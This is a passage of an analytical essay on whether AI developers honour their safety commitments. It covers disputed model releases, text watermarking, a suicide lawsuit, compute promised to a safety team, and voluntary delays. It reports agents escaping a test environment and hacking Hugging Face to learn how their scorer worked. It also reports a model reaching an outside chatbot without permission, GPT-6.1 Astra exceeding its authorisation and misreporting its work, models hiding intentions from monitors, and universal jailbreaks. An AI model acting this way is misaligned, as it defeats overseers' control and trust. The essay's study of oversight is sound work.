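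The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains other results that look at least as worrying. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards on many different requests, and found six that worked on every example they were required to try. AISI took about ten hours to develop one that worked on about 78 percent of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI concluded that the risk was "sufficiently minimized", partly because such jailbreaks are hard to find and its monitors could still catch anyone who used them. The misalignment requirement was definite enough to argue about, but "sufficiently minimized" is too loose a standard for a critic to show a breach.

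### Gemini 3 Deep Think

The dispute over Google began on 12 February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when Google released an upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

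Part of that gap may come from the mode, which gives the model more time to think. Even so, a score almost three times as high should count as a material increase.

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked a follow-up question, Google said it had also carried out "additional safety evaluations", which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google answered questions about its safety by citing tests of an older one.

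The timing is weak evidence for that suspicion, because a company of Google's size can easily have two related releases ready in the same month. Also, the account of Google's answers comes from its accuser. The rule as quoted requires Google to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. If the additional evaluations were thorough and Google finished them before the launch, it may have followed its rule without showing that it had.

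*AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, September 2025) reported that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind was failing to keep its public commitments on testing and transparency by using "a novel way to release new models".

Google was able to evaluate a model of this kind and publish a card for it, since it did both for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the Midas Project is right, Google could have waited a week and released the upgrade with the new card. A week's delay would have been minor for a company with its resources, so refusing it would be a bad sign. But outsiders would have seen the same thing if Google had tested the model properly and kept the results private, so the case is better evidence about Google's openness than about its willingness to delay a model.

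### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, its safety framework under California law, sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for these models gave no tiers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times by failing to publish the loss-of-control assessment that its framework required.

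OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it still regarded as its main framework.

This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI reused much of the older framework's wording in the new one, so a reader can usually work out the missing tier.

| What the model can do | Level in the Preparedness Framework | Tier in the Frontier Governance Framework |
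|---|---|---|
| Automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High | 2 |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Critical | 3 |
| Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | High | 2 |
| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat | Critical | 3 |
| Match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection | None | 2 |

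OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, for example, which corresponds to Tier 3. A reader can't match a rating to a tier for loss of control, in the last row, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. Its levels for AI self-improvement cover only part of the problem.

OpenAI tested some related behaviour, and its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as getting around controls or making unauthorised transactions. But that comparison doesn't determine a tier, because a new model can be less likely than the old one to evade its controls and still be better at doing so undetected.

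It is less clear that OpenAI promised to publish a tier. In the framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". Forlini describes the framework more strictly, as requiring OpenAI to assign each new model a tier in every category.

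In one sentence, OpenAI states without such a qualification that it reviews the tiers for each category of risk when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after its safeguards. If OpenAI did this for Astra, it should have had either a tier for loss of control or a reason for not assigning one, and it could have published whichever it had. If it didn't, it skipped a step described in its legal framework. The system cards don't show which happened.

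Publishing a tier would have required very little of OpenAI. The framework doesn't attach fixed safeguards to each tier, so even a high one wouldn't automatically have delayed a release. A high tier for loss of control would have been embarrassing soon after the Hugging Face breach, but much less of a sacrifice than losing six weeks of revenue. OpenAI may also have lacked a reliable way to measure the exploratory tiers. The omission is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would delay a model to keep a promise, and better evidence of how carefully it follows a legal document it wrote.

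California's authorities are responsible for deciding whether OpenAI broke the law in either dispute. After the GPT-5.3-Codex release, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Outsiders therefore can't infer from the lack of an announcement that the state investigated the company and cleared it.

### What the disputes share, and what a list of them leaves out

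All three developers had tested their models, and their critics mostly accepted the results. Nobody disputes, for example, that Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9 percent or that OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The developers and critics disagree about whether a rule covered a programming model, a model without proven autonomy, or an upgrade to an existing product, and whether an assessment under one framework could replace one under another.

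In each dispute, the developer interpreted its own rule when it had a model to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such questions before a release.

A greater ability to make AI safe would have settled few of these arguments. xAI couldn't have used a better honesty test to determine whether its limit applied to programming models. The exception is GPT-5.3-Codex, because a robust test of long-range autonomy would have either supported OpenAI's main defence or ruled it out.

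xAI's release looks the most like a plain breach. Gallagher lists it under "ignoring the rules", while she accuses OpenAI, over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google of "evading" theirs. xAI also appears to have the least safety capability of the three. The AI Lab Watch post says that it has only a few safety staff, and the Future of Life Institute graded its risk assessment well below that of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is tempting to conclude that the least able developer is also the least willing to keep its word. But xAI's rule was the only one of the four with a number in it. If OpenAI had promised to withhold any model for which testers could find a universal jailbreak, GPT-5.3-Codex would have been just as plain a breach.

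We also can't tell from these cases how often developers break their rules. The Midas Project looks for suspected violations, so a developer that quietly delays a model for two weeks to finish a safeguard is unlikely to appear in its records. If its list had four entries, developers could have broken a rule in four of the 400 releases it applied to, a rate of 1 percent, or in 16 of 40, a rate of 40 percent, with 12 breaches going unnoticed.

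The watchdog is also more likely to notice a breach when the developer discloses more. xAI published the 71.9 percent figure itself, and OpenAI volunteered that its monitoring fell short of what a Safeguards Report would need.

The group's earlier work avoided part of this problem. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025) describes a tracker that assessed all sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments and found that most had not fully kept them. Because no signatory was left out, "most" is a meaningful proportion. But the Seoul commitments largely concerned whether companies adopted safety policies. To learn how often companies follow those policies, a researcher would need a list of every release that a rule applied to, including models that a developer delayed or withheld without telling anyone.

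## Internal documents and staff testimony

Some decisions that developers make privately become public later through leaked documents, lawsuits and staff who resign. This evidence can show what a company knew and what options it considered, while system cards rarely do. The clearest record concerns a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT, which OpenAI built and then left unused for years.

### How a text watermark works

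A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark replaces some of this randomness with a pattern that only someone with a secret key can recognise.

In a simple version, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to make a new division of the vocabulary into green and red halves at each step, then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. A detector with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens.

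Ordinary text should be about half green. Suppose the watermark raises the share to 65 percent. In a passage of 200 tokens, the detector then finds about 130 green ones, a count that fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would reach by chance. In a passage of 40 tokens it finds about 26, which about one in 25 unmarked passages would reach. Editing also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half the tokens in the longer passage, the green count falls to about 115 or lower, and about one in 50 unmarked passages would reach 115.

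Watermarking also requires more than one acceptable token. Where only one is correct, as in much of mathematics, the software can't favour a green token without making a mistake.

### The tool OpenAI left unused

Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum described OpenAI's watermark in the Wall Street Journal in August 2024, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes their main findings. OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years. The tool had been ready for about a year, and one of the people said, "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

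According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*, the internal documents described the watermark as 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The figure presumably means the detector caught nearly all marked text. We can't infer from it how often the detector would wrongly flag human writing.

OpenAI also had survey results, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quotes from the Journal. In April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69 percent of ChatGPT users surveyed that month expected false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. In a passage reproduced by the blogger ayjay (2024), the Journal reports that employees wavered between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish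 to attract and keep users.

The survey probably overstated the loss, because people often say they will abandon a product and then keep using it. Those who answered "less" could also have meant only slightly less. If 30 percent of users each cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by about 6 percent, which would still be a real sacrifice for a company competing for users.

### Were OpenAI's reasons good enough?

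On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI explained its hesitation in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said the watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing. But a user could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting those characters. This last trick works on schemes like the green and red one because the pattern depends on the preceding tokens, and deleting the characters changes those tokens.

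OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI because English isn't their first language. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written essay in 10,000, and teachers check ten million such essays, a thousand students face a false accusation.

The fact that people can easily get around the tool is a weak reason to leave it off altogether. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* considers it realistic to make evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content can be identified, but not to stop everyone. OpenAI accepted this reasoning for images. In early 2024 it began adding metadata that records an image's origin, while acknowledging that people could remove it.

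Willison argues that a watermark would be ineffective and would put its developer at a disadvantage, because a determined cheat could use another company's model. That is true of determined cheats, but many students are not very determined. If evasion had been easy for everyone, fewer users would have had a reason to object to the watermark, though some of the 30 percent may have been worried about false accusations instead.

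The concerns about stigma and false accusations are more serious, since a false positive for an essay can ruin someone's degree, but they are mainly reasons to limit who can use the detector. OpenAI could have marked the text and given the detector only to approved researchers. It had done something similar in May 2024, when it offered research labs and journalism nonprofits a tool for recognising its own images. That tool wrongly tagged up to about 0.5 percent of the non-AI images in OpenAI's tests.

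The fear of losing users therefore explains the delay better than OpenAI's public reasons do. But the documents that reached the press don't show how much weight OpenAI's leaders gave each consideration, and the leaders may have found the argument about non-native speakers persuasive.

### What OpenAI had promised

The 2023 voluntary commitment on identifying AI-generated content applies only to "audio or visual content", according to the text OpenAI published in July 2023. The White House's summary, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, sounds as if it also covers essays, because it describes companies developing "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI generated".

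OpenAI therefore didn't break this promise by leaving its text unmarked. The episode shows that OpenAI would leave a working tool unused when it expected to lose users, but not that it would break a commitment for the same reason. It is still relevant to the larger question because OpenAI had solved much of the technical problem and didn't add the solution to its product.

### How the law changed the decision

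Text watermarking became a legal requirement in the European Union in 2026. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The maximum fine is €15M or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) says the code requires an imperceptible watermark, except in texts under 200 tokens.

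On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark text in the EU. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the reason as "to comply with the EU AI Act". The company had extended watermarks to images in May and audio in July. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that the text watermark will be on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU. Customers can turn it on for some models, and at first only approved researchers and expert organisations will have the detector.

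OpenAI still had doubts about the technology. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found editing can weaken the mark. Engadget gives a detection rate of around 80 percent for shorter texts. But OpenAI now faced a penalty for leaving the watermark out. Its European rivals faced the same duty, so it no longer had to fear being the only company in Europe with a watermark. OpenAI has now made a promise about text as well, since its help page *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* ties its plans to its commitments under the European code.

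Other developers responded to the same law differently. *Anthropic to embed hidden watermarks in Claude AI content* (Canakci, 2026) reports that Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models everywhere they are used, not only in Europe. This applies to models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026. Anthropic also acted because of the law, but went further than the law required.

Google began watermarking Gemini's text before the law applied. Language Log quotes a May 2024 report that SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, could now mark text. That October, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at the company published a test in *Nature* on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated watermarked answers about as highly as unmarked ones. So a major rival was already using a watermark while OpenAI was still worrying about rivals that didn't. But few people outside Google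 could check a Gemini text for the mark, so Gemini's users had little reason to leave over it.

Google signed the European code in July 2026, which Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. It can still be hard to find out which outputs the company watermarks. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked whether text from the Gemini API has the watermark. Someone replied that it does and apologised for an earlier answer that said the opposite.

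OpenAI's new system, textGrain, also gives up some detectability to keep the model's answers varied. In Gumbel-max, a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed while working at OpenAI, the secret key completely determines the next token, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. In textGrain, the key replaces only a limited share of the randomness. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) calculates how this affects detection in heavily edited text.

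Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of n tokens in which a fraction n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing, and the chance that the model picks a token other than the most likely one is about n^(−q). As texts get longer, a detector can find Gumbel-max if 2p + q is below 1, but can find the basic form of textGrain only if p + q is below 1/2. For example, with 10,000 tokens, p = 0.25 and q = 0.3, a tenth of the tokens keep the watermark and the most likely token has a probability of about 94 percent. Gumbel-max meets its condition, since 2p + q is 0.8, but textGrain doesn't, since p + q is 0.55. This example is only illustrative, because the conditions are limits for very long texts. They also construct a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and is detectable where textGrain isn't, so keeping answers varied doesn't always require a watermark that is harder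 to detect.

### Messages that OpenAI's own software flagged

The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a detection system that was running, unlike the watermark. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and that side's lawyers choose the evidence that helps their client.

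The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that no safety mechanism ended the conversations or notified his parents.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had bypassed its safeguards in violation of the terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts before using it. It also said that the complaint had taken parts of his chats out of context.

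If the numbers in the complaint are right, OpenAI had the technical means to notice the danger. It is less clear how OpenAI should have used them. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Having a trained person read all those conversations would take a huge amount of work, and a mistaken alert could expose a teenager to an abusive parent. But these difficulties are much less of an excuse for doing little about an account that has been flagged hundreds of times.

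The problem was also partly a lack of ability. When the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. About a month later, it introduced parental controls that can alert parents to signs of acute distress. It may already have been working on them, but the speed suggests that it could have built them earlier if it had prioritized them.

The complaint rests mainly on product liability and negligence, not on a breach of a safety framework. Even if the parents proved every allegation, the case would show that OpenAI failed to act on a warning, which isn't quite the same as refusing to enforce a commitment.

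### How organisations learn to live with a gap

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them to, and that such rules often get in the way of the work. Managers then separate the rules from daily practice, which is called decoupling, and avoid close inspection because it would reveal the difference. Decoupling can last because the written policy brings the organisation support whether or not anyone follows it.

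*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) distinguishes policies that staff don't follow from policies that staff follow faithfully but that do little to achieve their purpose. For example, a developer might promise to test its models and not do it, or it might run every test and flag every dangerous message while its managers never act on the results.

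Either form of decoupling can occur at a company that does excellent safety research. The company could employ some of the best evaluators in the field, publish their work and attract customers with it, while the executives who decide on releases largely ignore it. But decoupling is a lasting pattern, so a single unused tool or disputed release isn't enough to establish it.

Decoupling can be a way of keeping up appearances, but the people in Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle Challenger were mostly conscientious. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how engineers at NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. When damage appeared after early flights, they analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and flew again. Each successful flight made the damage seem more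 normal, so the next instance needed less justification. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, the contractor's engineers warned that cold could stop the seals from working, but they couldn't prove it. Managers overruled them, and seven people died.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The staff had mostly followed their procedures, but what they considered acceptable had shifted. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule.

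AI developers could drift in the same way. OpenAI judged the risk from GPT-5.3-Codex "sufficiently minimized" although testers had found six universal jailbreaks, and that judgement might make it easier to accept eight in the next model. To show that this had happened, a researcher would need records of the internal reasoning behind a series of releases, as Vaughan had for the shuttle. Nobody outside the companies has those records, so normalisation of deviance remains a plausible explanation with very little direct evidence in AI.

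### Budgets and authority

Managers have more direct ways to stop safety work from affecting a product, and the simplest is to control the resources safety staff can use. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

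Jan Leike, who led the team with the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever had left days before Leike, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received its 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

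The promise was less definite than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and had therefore promised the team 20. Spread evenly over four years, that would be 5 units a year. If the company's total then grew to 300 units, even the full 20 would be under 7 percent of it. Less than a year of the four had passed when Leike left, so OpenAI could say it still had time to keep its word, but that argument became much harder to make after the company dissolved the team.

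OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is among the most informative cases, because keeping it required no scientific breakthrough. OpenAI had the computing power and chose how to divide it. If Fortune's sources are right, the company withheld what it had promised because it preferred to use it elsewhere. Withholding computing power also reduces a developer's ability to make AI safe, since a safety team without it will produce fewer tests and safeguards.

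A well-funded team may also lack the authority to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision.

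A chief executive who can overrule a committee may never have done so. Someone has to make the final decision, and the chief executive could also use this power to stop a release that the committee had approved. But the person with the final say is usually also responsible for the company's revenue, so they have to weigh the safety staff's advice against the losses that make commitments hard to enforce.

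Reporting lines can weaken the influence of safety staff even if no one overrules them. OpenAI reportedly moved its safety teams under its research organisation in 2026. This might help, because staff who work alongside the people training a model can find problems early and get them fixed. But their promotions and resources would depend on a manager whose main job is to produce better models. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident criticised a similar arrangement at one NASA centre, where the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director responsible for developing the shuttle's hardware. We don't know whose advice prevailed after OpenAI's change, so we can't say whether it made the company more or less likely to enforce its commitments.

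### Who is free to speak

Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from employees, and companies can limit what employees say. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta's non-disparagement agreement and "other suppression of dissent" at the company. In March 2025 Meta obtained an arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticising the company. Little of the book is about AI safety, but employees considering a safety complaint could see how Meta had responded to criticism.

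Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not enforce them. California's Senate Bill 53 has since protected some employees who report catastrophic risks, though it doesn't require them to tell the public.

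A statement is more credible when the speaker gave something up to make it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement even though he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic's old policy created pressure to conclude that its models were safe is credible for a similar reason, since he still worked there. Leike's account is a little harder to weigh because, although he criticised his employer under his own name, he joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks.

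The subject of a statement matters just as much. An employee can know at first hand that managers refused a request for computing power, and documents can confirm it. An employee who says that the company no longer cares about safety is judging other people's motives, often after losing an argument with them. Internal documents have the advantage of being written before any scandal, but whoever leaks them chooses which ones to leak. The Journal's sources had an obvious interest in showing that the watermark was ready, so they would have been less inclined to pass on a memo giving good reasons to wait.

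Departures further distort the public's view of what staff think. Imagine a company with 200 safety staff, of whom 20 believe that it breaks its promises. Half of those 20 leave, and eight of them criticise the company in public. Of the other 180, nine leave for ordinary reasons and one says something favourable. The public hears from eight critics and one defender, although 90 percent of the staff had no such complaint. If the company imposed strict exit agreements, the public might hear nothing, even if half the staff were unhappy.

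The number of public complaints is a poor way to rank developers, because a company with a large safety team has more people who understand its commitments and might object when it breaks them. Far more testimony of this kind has come from OpenAI than from xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Like the Midas Project's list, testimony misses most decisions that went well, because employees whose managers agreed to a delay have little reason to resign or leak anything.

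## When developers held back at a cost

Employees rarely leak a delay that their managers agreed to, but developers announce some delays themselves. Between February 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all postponed or restricted models, and Anthropic refused a demand from the US military. These decisions are the best evidence that developers will sometimes give something up for safety, but they vary widely in how much the developer gave up and whether it had promised to.

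### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report on an early and fairly small case. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei that people might use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make biological weapons. Anthropic was about to release the model, rivals were rushing to release their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61B. He told the team to take the time it needed to test rigorously. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

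Anthropic's policy committed it to weaken the model or postpone the release if the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and they weren't ready. The delay lasted only a week, although Amodei called the decision painful. Anthropic's safety capability helped to end the delay as well as to start it, because a developer with slower tests would have had to wait longer or release the model without knowing whether it needed the safeguards.

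Anthropic held back a model for much longer in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

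Anthropic's four-month delay is the longest delay of a model among these cases, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have been obliged to make it. It had dropped cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks before the April announcement, so no threshold in that policy required it to restrict a model for its hacking skills. The decision is good evidence of caution but weaker evidence that Anthropic would obey a rule it disliked. Anthropic could also keep selling its other models during the delay, so it lost only the extra revenue from a better model.

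### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over how a customer could use its model. The company's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Amodei refused on 26 February, two days after the company had dropped its pause commitment. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors and its own $200M contract.

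Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

This is the clearest example of enforcement among these cases. Anthropic had published its limits, an important customer wanted them removed, and the company kept them after the government threatened to punish it. Safety capability had little to do with the decision, since a company can refuse a contract term without any evaluation or filter. Amodei's argument that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons was a technical judgement, but his objection to mass surveillance didn't depend on any test.

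In the same week, Anthropic kept one expensive promise and withdrew another. The commercial case for safety partly explains why. Staff and customers could see at once whether Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, and many of them cared. The promise it withdrew was to pause, which it had never had to do, and far fewer of them would have noticed if it had.

### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

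Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's incidents and reports that Hugging Face detected this one about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible. If OpenAI had been monitoring these tests effectively, it should have known first.

OpenAI did have monitors at the time, and in February it was already reviewing its own staff's use of Codex after the fact. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian article relaying the Guardian's reporting, says OpenAI responded to the breach by expanding its use of other AI systems to watch its agents during tests. In September, Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported Sam Altman's view that the industry's older safety frameworks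 had focused on deploying finished models, and that developers now needed new tools for the development stage.

It therefore seems likely that OpenAI had a usable monitoring method and had not fully applied it to the tests that went wrong. Failing to use a method it had would reflect worse on OpenAI than not having one. But the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI could have extended its monitoring even if it was already watching these tests, and a system that reviews activity afterwards might have caught the attack too late.

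Better monitoring was also expensive. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report, describes a new system to examine models' internal reasoning and alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI said it would need 20 percent more computing power. The expense is a plausible reason OpenAI monitored less before July, though nobody has shown that a manager made that choice. According to the same report, OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model can learn to hide its intentions when it knows it is being monitored, so full monitoring might have failed too.

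### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It used the time to secure its research environments and monitor more of its work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run while it checked that the resulting model would behave as expected, and started the run on 28 August.

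OpenAI separately suspended any work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter controls, because it thought the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, a little under four weeks after it first said it could not rule out Critical capability.

The Astra hold meets all the conditions of a fair test. OpenAI had an evaluation, a rule that applied, and a finished or nearly finished product that it wanted to sell. It could have argued that the evidence was uncertain, as it had in February about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, but it treated the uncertainty as a reason to stop. The case's main weakness is that OpenAI also decided when the safeguards were good enough to resume.

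The September pause followed another incident. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, a model under test obtained answers from an outside chatbot although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models and said it would resume only when confident it had fixed the problem. It set no date, so the pause could have lasted a long time.

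OpenAI later said that this pause had a "real competitive cost", which is probably true, but a shortage of computing power may have reduced it. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is turning subscribers away can use training chips left idle by a pause to serve them, and the added revenue offsets part of what it loses by finishing its next model later. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this.

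### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The Korea Times reported that the model sometimes acted without users' permission and was not always honest about its actions.

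Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness". If an agent can't open a file, for example, it can stop and ask for access, which some users will find lazy, or it can look for another way in, which may go beyond what they allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but more likely to overstep. OpenAI could presumably have made it more cautious quickly by making it less useful, so the problem was to keep it within scope without making it lazier.

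OpenAI apparently solved the problem well enough to release a successor soon afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz listed GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new models on 19 November. Even if OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 on 1 October, the gap between that date and the successor's release was at most seven weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's ranking, which suggests OpenAI used the time to improve the model's behaviour.

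OpenAI gave up a launch, but its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than a month. Jain referred to an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, but OpenAI had never published that bar as a number, so it could have released the model without anyone being able to prove a breach. In that respect, the decision to hold back is more impressive. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same choice.

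Google's restraint is harder to assess. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first limited who could use it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Argon was one of them, the restrictions lasted only a few weeks. Companies also stage releases to find bugs or ration computing power, so Argon's limited release is weak evidence that developers accept losses for safety.

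### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays on 30 November about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants developers to move slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he proposes legislation to require this.

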